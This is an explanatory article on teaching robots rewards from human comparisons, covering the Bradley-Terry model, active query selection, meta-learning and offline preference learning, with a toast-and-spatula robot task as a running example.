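# Learning robot rewards from human comparisons without a simulator or costly trials

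## How does a robot learn what people want from comparisons?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot a task by asking a person which of two stretches of robot behaviour is better. A program fits a scoring function to the answers, and the robot then learns to behave in ways that score well. The method suits tasks whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to specify. Researchers usually produce the behaviour in a simulator, where a robot can fail thousands of times and use only some computing time. For many household tasks, no simulator is good enough, and every failure on a real robot takes time and may break something.

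In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. At each moment, the arm and its surroundings are in some state, which includes details such as the joint angles and the toast's position, and the arm takes an action, such as turning a joint at a certain speed. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action. A rollout is one run of the policy on the physical robot, here from the first reach for the spatula until the toast comes to rest. The reward is a number for each step, and its sum over a trajectory measures how good that trajectory was. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase this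 sum.

### Why compare?

Somebody has to supply the reward. An engineer can write one by hand, but only using things the robot can sense. Rewarding the robot for bringing the toast close to the middle of the plate sounds reasonable, but the robot could earn that reward by pinching the slice in its bare gripper or dropping it from a height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg to argue that a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted.

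The person could instead steer the arm through the task and have the robot copy the motions or infer a reward from them. This works only if the person can control the robot well. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) attributes poor demonstrations to awkward remote control, robots with many joints to coordinate, and the limits of human cognition. Skilled operators are also scarce for some tasks (*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, 2026).

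To compare two attempts, a person only has to recognise which is better. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging robot movement.

Comparisons may not always seem easier to people than demonstrations. Bıyık ran a user study of a method that learns a reward from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. Participants rated the robot as significantly better at the task than one trained on demonstrations alone, but the study found no evidence that they thought the method was easier to use. Comparisons also provide little information, since a choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit, while a demonstration gives an action for every time step.

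### From answers to a reward

The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a state and an action and returns a number. A preference query is one request to a person to say which of two trajectories or segments is better. To fit the first to answers from the second, researchers need an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices, and most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of trajectories A and B, then

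P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The chance that a person prefers the first option depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first total is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who wins.

Training starts from a reward model with arbitrary weights and changes them to make the recorded answers more probable. The quantity it reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single answer is

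loss = −ln P(the answer the person gave)

Suppose the reward model currently gives trajectory A a total of 2 and trajectory B a total of 1. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they choose B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each answer changes the gap between the totals. Choosing A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while choosing B narrows it with a strength of 0.73, so the answer that contradicts the model moves it nearly three times as far as the one that agrees.

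People sometimes choose the wrong option by mistake. When two totals differ by 10, one such mistake adds 10 to the loss, and training will change the reward a lot to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from any single answer at about 3. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

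Some properties of a reward can't be determined from comparisons, however many answers people give. If 10 is added to the reward of every step, the totals for two 25-step segments both rise by 250, so the difference between them and every predicted choice stay the same. This is harmless as long as all rollouts last equally long. But if a rollout ends when the toast reaches the plate, a robot that earns 10 for every extra step has a reason never to finish. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero because their data could not determine the level. They also removed early endings from their tasks, though this was because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the goal.

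*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what even unlimited answers can't determine about the reward. Suppose we assign any number Φ to each state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where γ is a discount factor just below one. In the discounted sum over an endless trajectory, the additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state). If all starting states share the same Φ, both trajectories in a query shift by the same amount, so no comparison of whole trajectories can detect the change. The change also doesn't affect which policy is best, so it doesn't matter to a robot that finds the best policy. Adding a constant to every step's reward is the special case in which Φ is the same for every state.

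In theory, a robot can learn the scale of the reward from a person's mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the more often a person picks the worse of two trajectories, the smaller the difference in reward between them. If the person never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the order of the trajectories, and multiplying every reward by ten would fit those answers equally well. Noisy answers are therefore more informative than perfect ones under this model. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on each pair being compared many times, and a real project can't count on either condition.

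### The loop of 2017

Earlier researchers had learned from comparisons on small problems, often with features of the task picked by hand. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks with three processes that ran side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulated environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
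2. A program cuts pairs of segments, one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as short films. It favours pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagree, an early form of active query selection.
3. A training routine refits the reward models to all the answers so far and passes the new reward back to the first process.

People have to keep comparing behaviors throughout training because a better policy reaches states that the first comparisons didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

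On eight simulated robotics tasks, robots trained on about 700 human or programmed answers performed nearly as well as robots trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The program based its answers on the known reward. People's answers were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on one task where people did better.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 queries, which took a person less than an hour to answer. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. This comparison covers only one behaviour and was judged by the people who built the method, but it fairly illustrates what the method is for.

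### Two costs

In the same OpenAI account, the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience while the person spent less than an hour answering. This hardly mattered because the simulator ran much faster than real time. Christiano and colleagues designed the method to save human effort, writing that an agent's interactions with its environment "are often radically cheaper than human interaction".

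On a physical robot, by contrast, collecting rollouts takes longer than comparing them. Running 1,000 one-minute rollouts, with 30 seconds after each for somebody to put the toast back on the tray, would take 25 hours, not counting breakages. Resets account for more than eight of those hours. Pairing the rollouts off gives 500 queries. The people in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to answer a query about short clips, and at that pace 500 answers take between 25 and 42 minutes. Watching every pair in full, side by side, would take a little over eight hours, which is still only a third of the robot's time.

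Recent work on physical robots uses far less data. For the toast task, Torne and colleagues used 148 recorded demonstrations, 128 rollouts and 295 compared pairs. For setting a table, they used 270 rollouts and 325 pairs. They say the kind of reinforcement learning that suits a simulator needs too much data for a real robot, so they chose a method that can keep reusing old trajectories.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, concludes that human verdicts are the closest to the intended task but are costly and sparse. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, most preference research in robotics avoids the expense by using a scripted labeller, a program that answers in place of a person. When a paper reports that a few hundred answers were enough, it is worth checking whether they came from a program,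 because people get tired and change their minds.

A team may spend more robot time to give people clearer choices and so ask fewer questions, or save robot time by asking more questions about the behaviour it already has. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) aim to keep both robot time and the number of questions low.

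### Where the behaviour comes from

Training in simulation saves robot time, and for some tasks it works very well. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once, and policies trained in simulation that can walk a robot over rough ground or beat human champions at drone racing. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because a policy can succeed if it tolerates the differences between simulation and reality.

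Toast is harder to simulate. To run quickly, simulators usually treat objects as rigid and contact as a few points with simplified friction. Aljalbout and colleagues say this causes problems including unstable grasps and forces that do not exist in reality. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) similarly reports that most available simulators sacrifice realism in soft materials, changing friction and contact at several points to limit computation. A slice of toast that bends, crumbles and drags on a spatula involves all of these. Cloth is hard for a related reason. Grippers without a sense of touch close at nearly full force, which leaves almost no room for layers of fabric between the jaws, and *SimWeaver* (2026) reports that a real robot usually cannot carry out simulated trajectories in which the cloth passes through solid objects. People are also difficult, because simulators tend to replace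 them with simple figures that follow preset movements, which a policy can learn to exploit.

Sometimes there is no simulator. To build one, somebody would have to model this kitchen, this tray and this bread, including friction and stiffness, which are hard to measure and change over time.

A poor simulator is especially harmful when people judge behavior shown in it. A person may prefer a quick flick of the spatula that works only in simulation. A less obvious problem, which follows from the results of Skalse and colleagues, is that comparisons do not constrain the reward for events that cannot happen in the simulator. If simulated toast never tears, people's answers give no information about tearing, and the network could assign any reward to a torn slice on the real robot.

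A preference query can come from a simulator, the physical robot, recordings or a learned dynamics model. The physical robot's behaviour is faithful by definition, but every pair requires two rollouts unless the team reuses old ones, and an untrained policy can do damage during a rollout. Recordings require no new robot time, but people can only compare what some robot has already done. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) showed a person segments cut from an offline dataset, meaning recorded behaviour that can be replayed but not added to during learning. A learned dynamics model is fitted to recorded behaviour to predict what follows from an action. Liu and colleagues used one to generate trajectories and ask about them before any robot had carried them out. Such a model needs data of its own, possibly a lot, but it can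 serve many users with different tastes.

A team can use both recorded demonstrations and new rollouts. Torne and colleagues began with comparisons between recorded demonstrations, trained a policy, ran it on the robot arm and added the new rollouts to the pool for the next round of comparisons.

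## How many comparisons does it take, and which should be asked?

The number of answers a robot needs depends on how many different rewards those answers have to tell apart. The easiest case is a reward with only a few unknown numbers in it. An engineer picks some measurable features of a trajectory, such as how gently the toast lands and how fast the arm moves, and assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of them:

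R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The person's answers then only have to settle the weights.

### Cutting down the possible weights

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) began with every possible set of weights and chose each preference query to eliminate as many as possible. Suppose trajectory A scores 0.8 for gentleness and 0.3 for speed, while trajectory B scores 0.5 and 0.7. A scores 0.3 higher on gentleness and 0.4 lower on speed, so a person who prefers A must give gentleness at least 1.33 times the weight of speed. If we picture each set of weights as a point in a ball, every query cuts the ball through its centre, and the answer determines which half to keep.

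Since people make mistakes, the program makes weights that fit an answer badly less likely instead of discarding them. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer the person gave. The volume removed is the total probability lost in this step. Because either answer is possible, the program looks for the pair that removes the most volume in the worst case. If p̄ is the chance that the person prefers A, averaged over the current probabilities of the weights, then choosing A removes 1 − p̄ of the volume and choosing B removes p̄. The best query has p̄ = 50%, where either answer removes half.

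If each answer rules out half the remaining possibilities, fixing four weights to within a tenth of their range takes at least 14 answers, because there are 10,000 combinations. People need more in practice. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) had ten people answer 150 queries about a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, each with four features. The car drove sensibly after about 70 answers, and the robot tossed reasonably well after about 100. Mistaken answers explain some of the gap, and later queries are also less informative than early ones. Unusual preferences may also slow learning. One person preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses for the sake of speed. Even after 150 answers, the weights for these two people were less certain than those for the others.

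Both methods generate new trajectories to ask about, so they need a way to predict the results of the robot's actions. Bıyık and Sadigh used simulators, and they warn that safety-critical systems would need further research to keep the search from trying unsafe actions. Without a simulator, the robot has to perform the two trajectories the program generates for each query, so each query avoided saves two rollouts. The team can avoid these rollouts by choosing among recorded trajectories instead.

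### Ten questions at a time

Finding the best pair is slow because, for each query, the program has to search through possible trajectories and draw a fresh sample of plausible weights. In the five simulated tasks that Bıyık and Sadigh timed, this took between 79 and 189 seconds. Even at 79 seconds, somebody answering 150 queries would spend more than three hours waiting. Choosing ten queries at a time cut the average to between four and six seconds per query, or about 14 minutes for all 150.

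The ten highest-scoring queries tend to be nearly identical. Successive elimination, the best of the batch methods, therefore starts with the 200 highest-scoring queries and repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar ones until ten remain.

Batches usually need more answers, because the program can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second query. In a test on a simple artificial system, with a scripted labeller that made random mistakes, choosing one query at a time needed the fewest answers. In two other tasks, a lunar lander and the ball-tossing robot, choosing one at a time did worse than batches, probably because the search got stuck on poor queries. The timing comparison also favors batches somewhat, because the batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance, while the slower one-at-a-time method built each pair from scratch.

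Asking for comparisons in batches saves computing time and waiting, but it doesn't reduce the number of trajectories the robot has to perform, and may increase it. It also lets a team record 20 rollouts in one session and show them to people later.

### What is an answer worth?

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a query that shows the same trajectory twice. The person is equally likely to pick either copy whatever the weights, so p̄ is exactly 50%, but the robot learns nothing from the answer. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually settled on another pair first. Near-copies are a more common problem. If a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible, volume removal leads to a query comparing 4.9 with 5.1.

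To detect such queries, the program has to look at the separate predictions behind the average. These can come from a reward ensemble or from a sample of plausible weights. Each member i gives its own probability pᵢ that the person prefers A, and p̄ is the average. Researchers use three measures:

- **p̄(1 − p̄)** is the variance of the person's answer. It peaks at 0.25 when p̄ is 50%.
- **Disagreement** is how widely the pᵢ vary, usually their standard deviation.
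- **Information gain** is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward, in bits. It equals H(p̄) minus the average of H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is 1 bit for a coin toss, 0.47 bits for a 90% chance, and zero for a certainty.

| Predicted chance of preferring A | p̄(1 − p̄) | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the members 90%, half 10% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 bits |
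| Half the members 60%, half 40% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 bits |
| Every member 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Every member 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the average is 50%, so the answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss and has 1 bit of uncertainty. Under any single member's reward, the person would be fairly sure, and only 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain. The answer is therefore expected to provide 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. When every member gives 50%, the answer also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the person would be guessing under any member's reward, so the expected information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The first measure, p̄(1 − p̄), has the same value in both cases.

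Easy questions are often informative because information gain is high when the ensemble's members disagree about what the person will say and a person with any of those rewards would find the choice easy. Disagreement only partly captures the second condition. If half the members predict a 30% chance that the person picks the first option and half predict 70%, the disagreement is 0.2 and the answer provides 0.12 bits. If half predict 60% and half 100%, the disagreement is still 0.2, but the answer provides 0.24 bits because half the members predict that the person would have no doubt.

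Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people on a physical Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. Each person answered 30 queries, half from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain answers. The researchers didn't compare the final behaviour on the Fetch robot because computing the best trajectory was too slow. The evidence for faster learning per answer therefore comes from simulated tasks with a scripted labeller, while the physical robot tests showed only that people found the questions easier.

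Information gain also gives a rule for when to stop. The program subtracts a penalty, in bits, from each query's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every query. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal for a program that selects queries by information gain, and tested it with a scripted labeller. Their penalties reflected things such as the person's time and how hard a query was to interpret. On a physical robot, it would make sense to include the effort of running the two rollouts as well, so that the program could choose a query about existing recordings over a slightly more informative one that needs new behaviour.

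### Starting from demonstrations

Comparisons are least efficient at the start. According to Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, active methods take a long time to find roughly the right weights and then home in on the exact ones quickly. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations for the rough part. The person first steers the robot through the task, and the program assumes that people are exponentially more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher rewards. This gives each set of weights w a starting probability:

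P(w) ∝ exp(β × total reward of the demonstrations under w)

β reflects how well the person can steer. If β is zero, the demonstrations have no effect and all weights start out equally likely. A large β concentrates the probability on weights under which the demonstrations score highly. Comparisons then narrow this distribution as before.

DemPref also uses the demonstration in the queries. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the best of the three carries over to the next query. Every query therefore includes at least one sensible attempt, even if the search for new trajectories goes badly. Three trajectories have six possible orders, so a ranking can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two.

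In simulated experiments, DemPref learned significantly more efficiently than learning from comparisons alone. Palan and colleagues also had 15 people use it to train a physical Fetch arm with seven joints to reach for a target, which took about 30 minutes of human time. The participants rated DemPref as more successful than learning from demonstrations alone and preferred to train the robot this way. This study had no group that used only comparisons, so it doesn't show how many answers the demonstrations saved. The demonstrations also require robot time, since somebody has to steer the arm before the first query.

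### Rewards with thousands of weights

A weighted sum of features can't represent a preference for a spatula tilted neither too much nor too little unless the engineer includes a feature for it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, a more flexible model that usually assumes only that similar trajectories have similar rewards. It predicts a trajectory's reward from people's comparisons of similar trajectories, and the prediction becomes less certain as the similarity falls. The program can therefore still choose the most informative query. But an engineer usually still has to choose the features, and there can't be too many, because with dozens of features hardly any two trajectories are similar.

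Neural networks can learn their own features, but choosing queries for them is harder. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) selected queries on which an ensemble of networks disagreed. The two segments often looked identical to people, because networks can make opposite predictions based on a difference in joint positions too small to notice. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip queries and chose more queries at random. A scripted labeller can detect such differences, but the benefit still varied. Selecting by disagreement clearly helped in a drawer-opening task and made no difference in some others.

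Information gain should do better, but calculating it takes many plausible reward models, and training a separate network for each is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a cheaper way. Their standard network has more than 4,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. They used 68 answers, which contain at most 68 bits, so the answers could never settle each weight separately. Their method restricts how the weights can change:

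1. Train one network on eight answers, saving its weights at 200 points along the way.
2. Find the main directions in which the weights moved, and from then on allow changes only along these.
3. After each new answer, update the best estimate and its uncertainty with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements.
4. Draw 100 sets of weights from the result and use them to pick the next query by information gain.

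Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 benchmark tasks with recorded behaviour, so learning the reward needed no new rollouts. A scripted labeller gave all 68 answers per task, and 5% to 15% of them were wrong. The new method predicted unseen answers better than three of the four other methods and about as well as the fourth, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. A version for camera images needed 150 scripted answers to get started, instead of eight, and did about as well as an ordinary ensemble.

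Surprisingly, the new method did almost as well with random queries as with carefully chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing queries by information gain did help an ordinary ensemble a lot. But when Zhou and Biyik switched to answers crowdsourced from people, no method predicted them well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. They suspect that the crowd's tastes were too varied for a method designed to learn from one person. That may be right, but the evidence that active query selection helps neural networks still comes mostly from scripted labellers. Policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well, even though some of the models predicted answers better.

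The researchers also used real robot data from five WidowX arms doing tasks such as putting a block in a bowl. The dataset recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, so they paired successes with failures and counted the success as preferred. This required no human comparisons of trajectories and no new robot trials. Only three tasks had enough successes and failures. The new method and its slow rival again predicted best, but the researchers did not train a policy in this test.

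Success labels take little effort to collect, but they are a limited substitute for preferences. Twenty successes and 20 failures make 400 pairs, yet those pairs contain no more information than the 40 labels. The labels also can't show which of two successful attempts was gentler. In this test, the reward model received only the gripper's position and rotation and whether it was open, so it had to judge success without information about the block.

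Robot behaviour that nobody has compared can still help train the reward network. Rewards that encode dynamics, or REED, also trains the network to predict what happens after each action, using everything the robot has done. The network learns from this data to represent things like contact and movement, so people's answers only have to teach it which of these matter to them. This reduces the number of answers needed. Because the method relies on the robot's past experience, it suits a team that already has plenty of recordings and helps less when a team has few.

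### Borrowing answers from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers shouldn't need to start from nothing when it learns to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a reward model on earlier tasks, using a technique called meta-learning. It looks for starting weights ψ that minimise

sum over earlier tasks i of Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ))

where Lᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on task i's answers, ∇Lᵢ is its slope, and α is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets is the set of weights after one training step on that task. So the technique doesn't look for weights that already suit every task, which may not exist. It looks for weights that fit any of them after a little more training. On a new task, the program collects answers in small groups, and after each group it goes back to the pretrained weights and retrains on all the answers so far.

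On six new tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the pretrained model generally matched PEBBLE, which learns every task from scratch, with a twentieth of the answers. It needed 200 answers for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. A scripted labeller gave all the answers.

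The 20-fold saving doesn't count the queries used in pretraining. Pretraining covered ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 queries per variation, or 1.5 million scripted answers. A simulator can generate these answers automatically because the rewards are already known. If people had to give them, the method would have to be used on somewhere between 30 and 400 new tasks before it saved as many answers as pretraining required. The method didn't save robot time either, because the simulator supplied all the behaviour.

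Tests with people used smaller budgets of 36 and 48 queries for two simple simulated tasks, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Skipped queries counted toward these totals. One expert user did most of the tests, and three other people tried one of the simple tasks. The pretrained model learned to close the window, while PEBBLE failed completely. On the door, PEBBLE made real progress, probably because slamming the arm into a door closes it, while the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. In the task with four users, the method worked well as long as a person's answers agreed with the intended reward at least 75% of the time.

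The final test used a physical Franka Panda arm, which had to reach a point or push a block to a target, with only the learned reward to indicate the goal. A scripted labeller gave 200 answers for each reaching goal and 2,000 for each pushing goal, after pretraining on hundreds of thousands more. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policies in a simulator and then ran them on the arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal.

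| Task | Pretrained | PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

Pretraining brought the arm closer every time, but on average it still did not meet the researchers' definition of success. Some of the error may come from the move out of simulation and from inaccurate tracking of the block, which the researchers blame for the difference between the two pushing goals. This test is weak evidence about robots without a simulator, since both the pretraining and the policy depended on one.

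*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and collects no human answers on the new task. People gave 100 answers for each of one to three earlier tasks. From these, the program learns to describe how two trajectories differ in terms that don't depend on the task, such as which one approaches the object more directly. It then matches each pair of trajectories from the new task with similar pairs from the earlier tasks and takes a weighted vote of their answers. It gives the resulting answer less weight if the matches disagree or the new pair looks unlike anything in the earlier data.

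On eight simulated tasks, PrefO2O did about as well as learning from scratch with a scripted labeller on the new task, and sometimes better. Few-shot pretraining did badly, even with 100 human answers on the new task. It had only 100 answers from each earlier task to pretrain on, which suggests that its 20-fold reduction in the answers needed depended on having an enormous number of scripted ones. PrefO2O also worked when the earlier answers were about a different robot, though it lost 5 to 15 percentage points.

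Wang and colleagues then moved two of the policies onto a physical Kinova arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and picked up and placed an object in 6 of 10. An older method that copies answers by matching the raw trajectories succeeded in 2 and 1 attempts, respectively. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, though the older method did worse on both tasks. The policies learned by trial and error in a simulator first, so the new method saved people's time but still needed a simulator.

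Copied answers can only cover what people cared about in the earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues list preferences of an entirely new kind as an open problem. People who compared attempts at stacking rigid cubes never had a reason to penalize a robot for tearing something, so somebody would still have to compare attempts with real toast.

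## Can the comparisons be drawn from recordings alone?

A team that has worked with a robot arm for months usually has recordings of it, including demonstrations, failed attempts and work on other tasks. People can compare clips from these recordings without using the robot, but the robot must then learn a policy from the reward learned from those comparisons, and ordinary reinforcement learning would need thousands of rollouts. Offline reinforcement learning learns the policy from existing data instead. Shin and colleagues combined it with comparisons of recorded clips in a method called offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), which needs neither a simulator nor a moving robot until the policy is finished.

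### From recordings to a policy

OPRL has six steps:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into segments and pair them up at random.
2. Ask a person about a few of the pairs and train a reward ensemble of seven networks on the answers.
3. Let each network pick a winner in every remaining pair, and ask the person about the pair that splits the networks most evenly.
4. Refit the networks with the new answer, then repeat step 3 until the budget for queries runs out.
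5. Use the learned reward to score every recorded step, including the steps in segments that nobody compared.
6. Run offline reinforcement learning on the scored recordings.

The disagreement in step 3 is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that pick the first segment. It is largest when the seven networks split four to three. This measure is cruder than comparing the predicted probabilities, because a 51% prediction counts as much as a 99% one.

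Step 6 needs a special algorithm. An ordinary one would estimate the value of actions that the robot never took in the recordings. Some of the estimates would be far too high, the policy would choose exactly those actions, and no rollout would ever correct the mistake. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Shin and colleagues mostly used advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions but copies the better ones more strongly. It looks for the policy π that maximises

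sum over recorded steps of log π(a | s) × exp((R − V(s)) / β)

Here, a is the action the robot took in state s, R is the total reward that followed in the recording, and V(s) is the average total reward that followed that state. The difference R − V(s) is the action's advantage, and β sets how much the advantage affects the weight. If β is 1, an action followed by a total reward 1 above the average gets a weight of 2.7, and an action followed by a total 1 below the average gets 0.37.

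### Behaviour that nobody recorded

In one experiment, the recordings showed a simulated point-like robot moving between random places in an open room. None contained a full counter-clockwise lap. One of the authors compared short segments and preferred those that went counter-clockwise around the room. The resulting policy circled the room indefinitely.

The weights in the formula make this possible. In some recordings, the robot heads east along the south wall and then turns north, while in others it stops or turns back. The learned reward is higher for the first kind, so the policy copies the robot's actions in those. On the east side, it copies other recordings in which the robot happened to be going north. Each copied action takes the robot to a place where some recording shows a good next action, until it completes the lap.

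A robot might combine recordings of handling toast in the same way. Some might show it sliding the spatula neatly under the slice but then dropping the toast, while others show it fumbling with the spatula but setting the toast down gently. A policy could join the good halves if both kinds of recording pass through similar states in between. This depends on coverage, meaning how well the recordings include the states a good policy would visit and the actions it would take. If no recording shows the robot setting a slice down gently, comparisons that favor gentleness won't teach it how.

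Shin and colleagues also recorded 1,000 random trajectories of a simulated cart with a hinged pole. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 of the 200 steps in each recording, while a policy trained to balance it did so for 111 steps. Another policy, trained on the same recordings to spin the pole counter-clockwise, did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the data. In a maze, a robot learned from 25 chosen queries to take a longer route to its goal and stay out of a forbidden area.

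### How close did the learned reward come?

Shin and colleagues measured performance on D4RL, a public collection of behaviour recorded mostly in simulators, with a scripted labeller answering the queries. On their scale, a policy that acts at random scores 0 and one trained offline on the true reward scores 100. In a small maze, where a ball has to reach a target, five random queries and five chosen by disagreement gave a score of 93.5, compared with 78.2 for random queries alone. Ten answers were therefore enough to score all the million recorded steps fairly well.

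Each average below covers three training runs. In the last two columns, the middle run counts four times as much as either the best or the worst run.

| Task | Random | Disagreement | Random, less affected by outliers | Disagreement, less affected by outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 101.6 |
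| Kitchen (robot arm) | 79.6 | 105.0 | 75.2 | 138.5 |
| Flow Merge (motorway traffic) | 110.1 | 89.0 | not given | not given |

Random queries beat disagreement-based queries by 21 points on Flow Merge, although Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that disagreement outperformed random queries on all five tasks. In the medium maze, the 15-point advantage of disagreement-based queries falls to less than 1 point when outliers count for less, so it came mostly from one or two bad runs with random queries.

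The advantage also depends on the algorithm in step 6. Shin and colleagues repeated some of the tests with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the recordings. With this algorithm, random queries beat disagreement in both mazes, by 87.0 to 54.8 in the small one and 41.1 to 33.1 in the medium one. They suspect that the methods for choosing queries and learning the policy interact in complicated ways. Each result comes from three runs, so some of the difference could also be luck.

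Six people tried the method in a pilot study, and all of them taught the robot to orbit the room. In the medium maze, their pooled answers led to a raw score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and about 45 for a random policy. Encouragingly, people's answers worked about as well as the scripted ones had.

However, the study does not support choosing queries by disagreement. The networks took too long to retrain while a person waited, so each participant answered 100 random queries, and the program then picked 15 of the answers to learn from. Picking 15 at random from the pool gave practically the same score, 122.5. When the program used only one person's answers at a time, random picks did slightly better, averaging 119.8 to 117.3. Shin and colleagues think that choosing carefully matters more when there are more pairs to choose from. That is plausible, but the participants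 in this study still had to answer all 100 queries, so the method did not save them any questions.

### When any reward will do

A good policy doesn't prove that the reward used to train it was good. Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in 17 datasets with zeros, or with a constant equal to the average reward, and trained policies as before. On several datasets, these policies did as well as those trained on the true reward, or about as well, and some did better. The scores are raw, so they are comparable only within a row.

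| Recordings | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Hopper, partly trained | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |

The formula for advantage-weighted regression shows why. If every reward is zero, the total R is 0 after every action and the average V(s) is 0 in every state. Each recorded step then has a weight of exp((0 − 0) / β) = exp(0) = 1, and the algorithm maximises

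sum over recorded steps of log π(a | s)

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions without using any reward. If an expert controlled the robot in the recordings, the policy will perform well too. Other offline algorithms also keep the policy near the recorded actions, so they can also succeed without a useful reward.

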